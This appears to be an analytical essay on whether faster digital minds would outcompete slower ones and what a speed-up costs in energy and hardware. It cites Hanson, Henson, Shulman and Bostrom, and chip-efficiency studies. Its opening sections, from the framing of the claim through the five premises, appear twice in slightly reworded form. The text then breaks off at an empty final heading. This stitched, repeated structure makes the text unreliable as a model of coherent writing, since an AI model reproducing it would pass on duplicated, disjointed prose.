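# Competition for speed among digital minds

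## The claim that the fastest minds win

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be a copy of a particular person's brain or an AI built from scratch. The term applies whether or not the mind is conscious. Software runs as fast as its hardware allows, so a digital mind could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. Some people worry that the fastest minds would win in markets, negotiation and politics, that everyone else would have to speed up or fall behind, and that no agreement to keep to a human pace could last.

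Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use the term more narrowly, to mean only computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible. The wider definition better suits a question about competition, because a system can outcompete others without having subjective experience.

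An emulation is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls it an "em." Most early writing about speed concerns ems, but nobody has made one yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the inner causal workings of a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. By this definition, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. Size is no longer the obstacle to emulation. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But its neurons are simplified, and its connections never change.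 A random process fills in the individual connections from brain-scan data, so the model doesn't hold any person's memories.

### Speed and subjective time

Speed, written *s*, is how much thinking a mind does per hour of clock time, with an ordinary human set at 1. Large values of *s* look plausible because neurons are slow. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and electronic signals can travel faster than nerve impulses by a similar factor. The paper concludes that humanlike digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions.

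The brain also works in parallel, with many slow cells active at once. A computer can split that work among many processors, and adding more finishes each second of thought sooner. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that an em with more processors runs faster if someone pays for them. Feng and colleagues gave a modest demonstration with their brain model. When they spread the whole model over four times as many nodes (the separate computers inside a supercomputer), it ran about 3.8 times faster, which is 94% of the ideal gain. A half-size model spread over eight times as many nodes ran about 5.7 times faster, only 71% of the ideal gain, because communication between the nodes began to slow the computation.

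Existing brain models are slow. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists earlier simulations on large computers, including a network of 1.86 billion neurons that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of biological time. A mind running at that rate would think at about 0.0004 times biological speed. Owners might also choose to run minds slowly to save money, an option *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* mentions. The saving is limited because a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* compares two ems and finds that the one running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same storage.

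Subjective time is time as a mind's own thinking counts it. It equals clock time multiplied by *s*.

| Speed (*s*) | Subjective time in one calendar day | Clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year |
| 10 | 10 days | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |

The table shows why some people want change to keep to a human pace. At speed 1,000, a mind would experience 10,000 subjective years in ten calendar years, roughly twice as long as people have been writing. Elections and court cases run on calendar time. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* asks how a legal system could cope with persons who think about ten million times faster than a human brain. To such a person, a one-year lawsuit would seem to last ten million years. *Digital minds takeoff scenarios* makes the related argument that a slower and later arrival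 of digital minds would ease moral, legal and social adjustment, but this concerns how soon such minds arrive and how quickly they multiply, rather than how fast each one thinks.

Extra subjective years also do not bring an equal amount of progress. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks, but he thinks their speed would add little to that growth. Most of it would come from stronger competition and from factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

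### Where the claim came from

Hanson was cautious about speed in his first treatment of the subject, published in the magazine Extropy in 1994. He called ems "uploads" then, and imagined the first of them looking for work in an economy full of ordinary people. A fast upload could master the textbooks quickly, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. Those colleagues would mostly be human, and the physical processes that workers manage would run at a pace that suits humans. Being much faster than everyone else might therefore not repay the cost of the hardware.

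An upload might have a job that requires 30 hours of its own thinking and 10 hours of waiting for human colleagues. At speed 1,000 the thinking takes under two minutes but the waiting still takes 10 hours, so the job goes about four times faster, and any further speed-up would save less than two minutes. If the colleagues also run at 1,000, the whole job takes about two and a half minutes. Hanson expected that as uploads became a larger part of the economy, communities that standardised on a high speed would become more economical. On this account the value of speed depends on how fast everyone else is running. A single mind gains little by running much faster than the humans it works with, but a large group could gain a great deal by speeding up together if its members dealt mostly with each other.

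Keith Henson, an engineer and veteran of the space-settlement movement, went much further in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012). He estimated from human reaction times that the brain has the equivalent of a 200-hertz clock, so ordinary hardware running at 200 megahertz would give a speed-up of a million. Henson thought people would want this speed-up for sex, because intelligence is attractive and part of seeming clever is thinking faster than the person one hopes to impress. Since everyone would have the same idea, the result would be a "Red Queen" race, named after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. He expected the race to go rapidly to the physical limit, which might be a hundred times higher still. Most of his article works out how small a community of such minds would have to be.

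Hanson (2012), in *Henson On Ems*, found the sexual motive for running fast unreasonable. Ems do not reproduce through sex, and economic competition would select against those who spent heavily on it. Some interest in sex would survive because it is deep in human minds, but not enough to set the speed of a whole civilisation. Hanson added that running a million times faster should cost about a million times more, and ems might not be able to afford that, just as most people today do not spend like billionaires however attractive it might make them.

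The objection about motive seems right, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for wanting speed, and Hanson himself noted that intelligence is valuable outside courtship. The objection about money is weaker than it looks. A mind at speed 1,000,000 pays a million times more per hour, but it also does a million times more thinking, so it can cover its costs if it can sell that thinking at the going rate. Hanson's reply is therefore an argument against an em buying speed as a luxury to show off, but it gives little reason against buying speed as an investment.

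"A million times more" also leaves the starting price unspecified. Henson assumed 20 kilowatts for each million-fold mind, which implies a fiftieth of a watt at human speed. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for the fast mind would cost $2 an hour. His hardware may be unrealistic, but with a base cost that low, the affordability argument is far weaker.

### Five premises and how to test them

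Neither author assembled the full argument that the fastest minds would win and that no slowdown could hold. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Owners of digital minds can buy speed.
2. Extra speed brings an advantage over rivals.
3. That advantage is worth more than it costs.
4. Winners grow at the expense of losers.
5. Nobody can enforce restraint.

Testing whether money can buy speed would require running the same mind at higher and higher speeds and recording the cost per thought, meaning the price of a fixed amount of thinking. Cost per hour is cost per thought multiplied by speed, so as long as the cost per thought stays flat, a mind at speed 1,000 costs a thousand times as much per hour as one at speed 1. Shulman and Bostrom expect roughly this at low speeds, with each further increment costing more as hardware nears its limits. The most important result would be the speed at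 which the cost per thought starts to rise.

The advantage of speed is harder to measure fairly, because a faster mind also does more thinking in the same time. As long as the cost per thought doesn't change with speed, a firm that can afford one mind at 1,000 times human speed could run a thousand copies at human speed for the same money. A fair test would give two sides equal budgets, with one side spending on speed and the other on more copies. I would be surprised if speed won in every kind of competition.

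## The claim that the fastest minds win

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether or not it is conscious. It might be a copy of a particular person's brain or an AI built from scratch. Software runs as fast as its hardware allows, so a digital mind could in principle think thousands of times faster than humans. If speed wins contests, the fastest minds would prevail in markets, negotiation and politics, everyone else would have to speed up or fall behind, and no agreement to keep to a human pace could last.

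*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses the term "digital mind" more narrowly, for computer systems capable of subjective experience. It surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible. The wider definition suits a question about competition better, because a system without subjective experience can still outbid one that has it.

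An emulation, or "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's shorthand, is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Most of the early writing about speed concerns ems, though nobody has made one yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the inner causal workings of a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. Size is no longer the obstacle to emulation. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model as big as a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But the model holds nobody's memories. Its neurons are simplified, a random process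 fills in the individual connections from brain-scan data, and those connections never change.

### Speed and subjective time

Speed, written *s*, is how much thinking a mind does per hour of clock time, with an ordinary human set at 1. Large values of *s* look plausible because neurons are slow. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and electronic signals can also travel faster than nerve impulses. They conclude that humanlike digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions.

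The brain also works in parallel, with a great many slow cells active at once. A computer can split that work among many processors, and adding processors lets it finish each second of thought sooner. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that an em with more processors runs faster, if someone pays for them. Feng and colleagues' brain model is a modest example. When they spread the whole model over four times as many nodes (the separate computers inside a supercomputer), it ran about 3.8 times faster, which is 94% of the ideal gain. A half-size model spread over eight times as many nodes ran about 5.7 times faster, only 71% of the ideal gain, because communication between the nodes began to slow the computation.

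Existing brain models are still slow. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists earlier runs on large machines, including a network of 1.86 billion neurons that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of biological time. If that network had been a mind, its speed would have been about 0.0004 times that of a biological brain. An owner might also choose to run a mind slowly to save money, as *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* mentions, but the saving is limited because a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one. In the example given in AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an em that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power and the same storage.

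Subjective time is time as a mind's own thinking counts it. It equals clock time multiplied by *s*.

| Speed (*s*) | Subjective time in one calendar day | Clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year |
| 10 | 10 days | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |

These figures explain why some people want change to keep to a human pace. A mind running at speed 1,000 would live through 10,000 subjective years in ten calendar years, roughly twice as long as people have been writing. Elections and court cases run on calendar time. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* raises the problem of a legal system that must accommodate persons who think about seven orders of magnitude faster than a human brain. For such a person, a one-year lawsuit would last ten million subjective years. *Digital minds takeoff scenarios* argues that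 a slower and later arrival of digital minds would ease moral, legal and social adjustment, but that argument concerns how soon such minds arrive and how quickly they multiply, not how fast each one thinks.

Progress also does not grow in proportion to subjective years. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks, but he thinks their speed would add little to that growth. He attributes the growth mainly to factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

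### Where the claim came from

Hanson's early article on the subject, published in the magazine Extropy (1994), is cautious about the value of speed. He imagined the first ems, which he then called "uploads", looking for work in an economy full of ordinary people. A fast upload could master the textbooks quickly. But people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, who would mostly be human, and the physical processes that workers manage would run at a pace that suits humans. Being much faster than everyone else might therefore not repay the cost of the hardware.

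Suppose a job takes 30 hours of an upload's own thinking and 10 hours of waiting for human colleagues. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes under two minutes but the waiting still takes 10 hours, so the job goes about four times faster and further speed hardly helps. If the colleagues also run at 1,000 times human speed, the whole job takes about two and a half minutes. Hanson expected that as uploads became a larger part of the economy, communities that standardised on a high speed would become the more economical ones. On this account, speeding up gains a single mind little in a human-paced world, but it could greatly benefit a large group whose members speed up together and deal mostly with one another.

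Keith Henson, an engineer and veteran of the space-settlement movement, went much further. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson (2012) estimated from human reaction times that the brain has the equivalent of a 200-hertz clock. Hardware running at 200 megahertz is unremarkable and would give a speed-up of a million. Henson thought people would want this speed to attract sexual partners, because intelligence is attractive and part of seeming clever is thinking faster than the person one hopes to impress. Since everyone would do the same, the result is a "Red Queen" race, named after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. Henson thought the race would quickly reach the physical limit, which might be a hundred times higher still, and calculated how small a community of such minds would have to be.

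Hanson (2012), in *Henson On Ems*, found the motive unreasonable. He argued that ems do not reproduce through sex, and that economic competition would select against those who spent heavily on it. Some interest in sex would survive because it is deeply rooted in human minds, but not enough to determine how fast a whole civilisation runs. Running a million times faster should also cost about a million times more, and ems might not be able to afford that, just as most people today do not spend like billionaires even if it might make them more attractive.

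The objection about motive seems right, but it doesn't address other reasons for wanting speed, and Hanson himself noted that intelligence is valuable outside courtship. The objection about money is weaker than it looks. A mind at speed 1,000,000 pays a million times more per hour, but it also does a million times more thinking per hour. If it can sell all that thinking at the going rate, it covers the cost. So Hanson's reply works against the idea that ems would buy speed to show off, but is much weaker against the idea that they would buy it as an investment.

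"A million times more" also doesn't specify the starting price. Henson assumed that a mind running a million times faster than a human would use 20 kilowatts, which implies a fiftieth of a watt at human speed. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for the fast mind would cost $2 an hour. His hardware may be fantasy, but with a base cost that low, the affordability argument is much weaker.

### Five premises and how to test them

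Neither author assembled the full argument, from the price of speed to the collapse of any slowdown. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Owners of digital minds can buy speed.
2. Extra speed brings an advantage over rivals.
3. That advantage is worth more than it costs.
4. Winners grow at the expense of losers.
5. Nobody can enforce restraint.

To find out whether money can buy speed, someone would have to run the same mind at higher and higher speeds and record the cost per thought, meaning the price of a fixed amount of thinking. Cost per hour is cost per thought multiplied by speed, so as long as the cost per thought stays flat, a mind at speed 1,000 costs a thousand times as much per hour as one at speed 1. Shulman and Bostrom expect something close to this at low speeds, with each further increment costing more as hardware nears its limits. The most important result would be the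 speed at which the cost per thought starts to rise.

The advantage of speed is harder to measure fairly, because a faster mind also gets more thinking done. As long as the cost per thought is the same at every speed, a firm that can afford one mind at 1,000 times human speed could instead run a thousand copies at human speed. A fair test would give both sides equal budgets and let one buy speed while the other buys numbers. The thousand copies should do just as well at checking a thousand contracts, but badly at a long chain of steps where each must finish before the next can begin, or in a race where the whole prize goes to whoever acts first. A firm can't buy more days before a deadline, however many workers it adds. Sandberg (2019), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, credits Örjan Ekeberg with first pointing out that time is a non-renewable resource.

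A faster mind can have a real advantage over a slower one and still make less money. Suppose a trading mind costs $1 an hour at speed 1, with cost rising in proportion to speed, and brings in $500 an hour at speed 100, $700 at speed 200 and $750 at speed 400. Its hourly profit is $400, then $500, then $350. The mind at speed 400 is less profitable than the mind at speed 200, even if it beats the slower mind every time they meet. A test of whether speed is worth its cost must therefore measure what the last increase in speed earned, because average returns would hide the loss from that increase.

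Winning contests matters in the long run only if the winnings pay for more fast minds. Hanson argued in Extropy that selection among uploads would favour whatever earned the best long-term return, since uploads can spend their returns on making copies. He was writing about values and the willingness to copy oneself. For the argument to apply to speed, faster minds would have to earn a higher return on the money invested in them, which could be measured. The difference need not be big. If two groups start with equal wealth and one grows 1% a month faster than the other, the slower group's share falls from a half to under a quarter in ten years.

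People whose share shrinks do not necessarily become poorer, however. Hanson also thought that interest rates might rise with the speed of the fast uploads, and that ordinary people who owned stock in the firms lending to those uploads could stop working and still grow richer. A test of the claim would therefore have to track who owns the fast minds, and whether slower people end up with less than they had before or only with less than the winners.

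Hanson was pessimistic about restraint from the start. He wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban on uploading would only delay it until some country went ahead, and that even a world government might miss covert copying. In *The Age of Em*, he allows that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with surveillance that is hard to manage. Both passages are about making and copying ems, not limiting their speed. Whether a speed limit would work depends on how many parties own enough hardware to break it and how reliably an inspector could tell a fast mind from a crowd of slow ones.

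### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"Faster beats slower" describes a single contest between minds that are otherwise alike. It requires only that speed be an advantage, and it may well be true of most contests.

"The maximum speed wins" is a much stronger claim, because it requires every increase in speed, up to the physical limit, to repay its cost. It fails in the trading example, where 200 is the most profitable of the three speeds. It also fails in Hanson's forecast. He assumes fierce competition, gives faster ems higher status, and thinks cost stays proportional to speed up to at least a million times human speed, yet his typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed.

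The claim that no slowdown can last depends on growth and enforcement, and it can be true even if nobody reaches the maximum speed. An agreement to stay at speed 1 could collapse and everyone could then settle at 1,000 without going on to a million, which would still be too fast for anyone who wanted change at a human pace. A slowdown might also last even if faster minds beat slower ones, provided that inspectors caught most cheats or that going faster alone earned as little as Hanson expected it to earn the first uploads.

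## Estimating the energy and hardware a speed-up needs

Whether owners of digital minds can buy speed depends on how cost rises as a mind runs faster. Nobody can yet measure this by running a human-like mind at several speeds, but the physics of computing suggests the rough shape of the cost curve.

The most common mistake in making this estimate is to confuse cost per clock hour with cost per subjective hour of thinking. Speeding up a mind raises the cost of each subjective hour only if the cost per clock hour rises by a larger factor than the speed does.

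Engineers can confuse power, which is energy per second, with energy per operation in the same way. Hannah Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company that designs chips to recycle their energy. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), she says that halving the clock speed cuts the energy by a factor of four. Power does fall by a factor of four, but the slower chip also does half as many operations per second, so each operation takes half the energy, not a quarter. Two slow chips therefore do the work of one fast chip with half the power.

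### Hanson's case for proportional cost

When an owner speeds up an emulation by spreading its neurons over more processors, each thought takes the same number of operations and each operation uses the same energy, so the cost per thought stays the same. Hanson's "top cheap speed" is the highest speed at which this roughly holds. He estimates it in two ways in the *Scales* chapter of *The Age of Em*.

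One estimate compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal travel limits the speed of an emulation the size of a brain, that ratio is its maximum speed-up. A smaller emulation could run faster.

The other estimate uses the time a neuron takes to fire. Real neurons usually need at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest known circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. A computer needs many circuit cycles to work out whether a neuron fires. Hanson assumes 10,000, because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. Ten billion divided by 10,000 gives a speed-up of a million.

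This result depends heavily on the circuits. A single transistor can switch far faster than a processor can complete a clock cycle, because in each cycle a signal has to pass through many gates in a row. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak clocks of 1.98 and 2.06 gigahertz on two of Nvidia's AI chips, the H100 and the GB200. At 2 gigahertz, 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, for a speed of about 4,000. To reach a million at that clock, the program would have to finish in 40 cycles. These figures assume that an emulation updates each neuron once every 20 milliseconds. If it has to do so every millisecond to get the timing right, the 4,000 drops to 200. Hanson adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are too expensive for the fastest circuits.

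Neither estimate includes the traffic between processors. If a brain model is divided into cubes, with one processor per cube and signals passing only between neighbouring cubes, then cutting each cube into 1,000 smaller ones lets the model run up to 1,000 times faster. Each small cube has a hundredth of the original surface, so the total surface that signals cross grows tenfold, and the traffic per thought grows with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy of sending one bit off the chip at 1 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation. The energy per thought therefore probably starts to rise before the processors themselves reach their limit.

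### Faster clocks in ordinary chips

Once adding processors stops helping, the owner has to run each processor faster. Ordinary chips use a technology called CMOS, in which each bit is a small electric charge. The power that goes into switching bits is approximately

P = C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Dividing by f gives the energy per operation, C · V², which doesn't depend on the frequency at all. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock would therefore cost nothing extra per thought.

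Transistors need a higher voltage to switch in time at a higher clock frequency. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, energy per operation grows as the square of frequency and power as the cube. Doubling the frequency then takes four times the energy per operation and eight times the power.

Real chips depart from this rule at both ends. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *The Joule Point*, ran 20 AI models on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) while capping the power at different levels. They fitted the results to

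P = P₀ + a · θ^β

where θ is the rate of work as a fraction of its maximum and P₀ is a fixed draw that the chip takes however slowly it works. If voltage rose in step with frequency, β would be 3. The median was 1.4 on a small card called the L4, 5.2 on the larger A100 and 8.0 on the A10G. Eight was the highest value their fit allowed, so the true exponent for the A10G may be higher. On the larger cards, the last bit of speed costs even more than the cubic rule implies.

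A chip draws much of its power even when it does little work. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 that drew 300 watts while handling one request at a time and 600 watts while handling 128. A slower clock spreads this fixed draw over fewer operations, so energy per operation is high at very low clock speeds as well as very high ones. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that a language model on an A100 used the least energy per operation at 0.9 to 1.0 gigahertz.

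Climbing the right-hand side of the U gives only a small gain in speed. Apartsin and Aperstein found that capping power on large GPUs at the most efficient level saved 29 to 31% of the energy per task and made each task take about 1.2 times as long. Going from that level to full power therefore raises speed by about 20% and energy per task by 40 to 45%. Raising power this way could not take a mind from speed 10 to speed 1,000, which would require more processors or a different kind of circuit.

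Energy is only part of the cost, because the chips also cost money. A firm that runs its chips at the efficient setting needs 1.2 times as many of them to do the same work. If its energy costs fall by 30% and its hardware costs rise by 20%, the firm saves money only if electricity was more than 40% of its original bill. Apartsin and Aperstein report that customers who rent GPUs by the hour get the lowest cost at the setting that wastes the most energy. For them, each thought gets cheaper as the chip runs faster, up to its maximum speed.

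### Reversible chips

Different circuits have a different cost curve. An ordinary gate connects its capacitance to the full supply voltage all at once and loses ½CV² as heat, whether the clock is fast or slow. An adiabatic gate raises the voltage gradually instead, over a time T. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the derivation. Moving a charge CV in time T takes a steady current I = CV/T. Pushing that current through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so over the whole ramp the loss is

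I²RT = (RC/T) · CV²

In an adiabatic circuit, the charge flows back into the power supply when the voltage comes down again. Taking twice as long over each operation halves the energy lost as heat. Energy used per operation is therefore proportional to speed, and power is proportional to speed squared.

For this to work, the chip must also avoid erasing information. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, the charge has no path back to the supply, and all its energy becomes heat (Thornton 2026, *RENESIS*). Chips that avoid erasure are called reversible, because they keep enough information to run each calculation backwards. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM proposed running the calculation forwards, saving the answer, then running it backwards to clear the memory (*How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). The simplest version of this method takes twice as long as an ordinary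 calculation.

Slowing down a real adiabatic gate saves energy only up to a point. Thornton adds two more terms to the gate's energy, a fixed loss and a leakage loss that grows with T, so the curve of energy against T is again U-shaped.

The best gate speed for a reversible chip minimizes the total cost of rent and energy per operation. Slower gates waste less energy per operation but do less work for the same rent. At gate speed f, rent per operation is h/f and energy cost per operation is e·f, where h and e are constants, so the total is lowest where the two are equal. Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. Above the best speed, the total rises slowly at first. Suppose an operation at the best speed costs 50 cents in rent and 50 cents in energy. With gates twice as fast, it costs 25 cents in rent and $1 in energy, or 25%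 more in total. With gates ten times as fast, it costs just over $5.

An owner should therefore keep the gates at their best speed and speed up the mind by adding more gates, for as long as the work can be divided among them. In reversible computing, a faster gate uses more energy per operation, but a faster mind uses more energy per thought only once the work can't be divided any further.

Most of this has yet to be achieved. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips, none of which reached the scale needed for a commercial product. He blames energy losses in the inductor, the coil that stores the returned energy between cycles, and proposes using superconducting coils instead. He estimates that converting a top AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of these coils.

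Vaire's reversible chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation when the company tested it in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. DeBenedictis told the magazine that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. But Earley told eeNews Europe that the company's first chip had only basic circuits (shift registers and adders) because most of the effort went into the power supply. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire aims to have a commercially competitive chip in 2027 or 2028. Von Hippel reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones.

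Simulations give a much smaller gain for now. Łukowski and colleagues found that their best adiabatic gate used about a fifth of the energy of an equivalent ordinary gate at 100 megahertz, a twentieth of the clock speed of a current AI chip, and saved less at higher speeds. Their comparison assumes that ordinary gates switch on every cycle. Ho and colleagues put the usual rate at around 10% of cycles, and an ordinary gate uses very little energy when it isn't switching, whereas the adiabatic gate charges up on every cycle. At 10% activity, the adiabatic gate would use about twice as much energy as the ordinary one.

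The energy a computation needs might not rise linearly with its speed. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* calls the linear relation the conventional wisdom and describes a proposal that challenges it.

### Landauer's limit and cooling

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* notes that two groups confirmed the limit experimentally in 2012. It also estimates that a computer with a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second, would lose about 3 kilowatts even at the limit.

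The limit sets a minimum energy for each bit erased, so any mind that erases bits has a minimum energy per thought, which is the same whether it runs fast or slow. Current chips use far more than this minimum. The table gives energies in femtojoules, which are thousandths of a picojoule. The last row comes from *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) and includes the energy of fetching and moving data.

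| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit, room temperature | 0.000003 |
| 4-bit operation on the best possible CMOS chip (Ho and colleagues) | 0.2 |
| Switching one CMOS gate (Ho and colleagues) | 0.1–100 |
| 16-bit arithmetic operation (Ho and colleagues) | 150 |
| Multiply-and-add on a whole AI system | 10,000–100,000 |

The best possible chip in the second row is about 200 times more efficient than the chips of 2023, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which excludes reversible designs. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, guessed that the energy of a gate operation would fall to Landauer's limit around 2035. Thornton puts ordinary switching at about a million times that limit in 2026, so a 200-fold improvement would still leave it far above the limit. Ordinary chips look very unlikely to reach the limit by Hanson's date, or at all.

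Estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by many orders of magnitude, but a middling figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 10 picojoules per operation, the low end of the table's last row, a mind at speed 1 would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, which costs $1 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. On Ho and colleagues' best possible chip, it would draw about 0.2 watts. Keith Henson's figures imply 0.02 watts, a tenth of that, so his million-fold mind would need something better than CMOS.

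Running computers at very low temperatures does not easily avoid the limit, because refrigeration also takes energy. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269°C and flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy at that temperature. This minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. However, even a perfect refrigerator would cancel the gain, because it would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, and real refrigerators need more.

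Heat is a problem at room temperature too. At speed 1,000, the 10-kilowatt mind uses 10 megawatts, before counting cooling and power delivery. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* gives a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.5 for those. If the owner spreads the mind over 1,000 times as much hardware, each chip runs no hotter than before. But a fast mind has a reason to stay compact, because signals take time to cross it, and heat is harder to remove from tightly packed chips. Hanson imagines em cities in which branching cooling pipes fill about half of the volume, bringing in an ice slurry and carrying out nearly boiling water. Melting a kilogram of ice and heating it to boiling absorbs about 750 kilojoules, so the 10-megawatt mind would need at least 13 kilograms of slurry a second, which is a lot for one mind but manageable for an industrial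 plant.

### Minds slower than people

At low speeds, the cost of memory limits what an owner can save by slowing a mind down further. The mind costs m + c·s per hour, where m is the cost of memory and c·s is the cost of computing at speed *s*. The two parts are equal at a speed of m/c. Halving the speed from ten times m/c cuts the hourly cost by 45%. Halving it from m/c saves 25%, and halving it from a tenth of m/c saves less than 5%. Slowing down also raises the cost per thought, because each hour's memory cost is spread over less thinking.

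In 2015 AI Impacts compiled figures on the brain's memory and computing for Hanson's book, and Hanson used them to estimate the slowest speed at which a digital mind is worth running. His estimates ranged from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth, at which one subjective second takes about 320 years. The estimate assumes that the prices of memory and computing keep falling at similar rates. If the price of computing falls faster, the slowest worthwhile speed rises.

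Many slow minds can take turns on one processor and share its fixed power draw, but each needs its own memory. The fixed draw of today's chips therefore doesn't impose the much higher floor it seems to. Even the top of Hanson's range is a million times slower than a person. Slowing a mind from speed 1,000 to speed 1 would save its owner almost 99.9% of the hourly bill, so memory costs give no reason to run a mind faster than a human.

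### Cost at speeds 1, 10 and 1,000

The table starts from the $1-an-hour mind and includes only the cost of electricity. It covers three cases, in which energy per operation stays constant, rises in proportion to speed (as in a reversible chip), or rises with the square of speed (as in an ordinary chip whose voltage rises in proportion to its clock speed).

| Energy per operation | Cost measured | Speed 1 | Speed 10 | Speed 1,000 |
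|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | per subjective hour | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Constant | per clock hour | $1 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Proportional to speed | per subjective hour | $1 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Proportional to speed | per clock hour | $1 | $100 | $1 million |
| Proportional to speed squared | per subjective hour | $1 | $100 | $1 million |
| Proportional to speed squared | per clock hour | $1 | $1,000 | $1 billion |

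A thousand minds at speed 1 would cost $1,000 an hour and do as much thinking as one mind at speed 1,000. If the cost per unit of thinking is the same at every speed, the fast mind would also cost $1,000 an hour. If that cost rises with the square of speed, the fast mind would cost a million times as much, and hardly anyone would buy it.

However, the four lower rows are too pessimistic because they assume that all of the extra speed comes from faster circuits. An owner would add processors first. Suppose adding processors works up to speed 100, and faster gates must supply the last factor of ten to reach speed 1,000. A subjective hour then costs $10 on reversible chips and $100 on ordinary ones, if ordinary chips could run that fast. An hour of real time costs $10,000 or $100,000. A firm might pay these steep premiums for a few urgent jobs. If adding processors works up to speed 4,000, as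 Hanson's 10,000 cycles imply at today's clock speeds, running a mind at speed 1,000 carries no premium on either kind of chip.

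## Reading the price of speed in today's AI services

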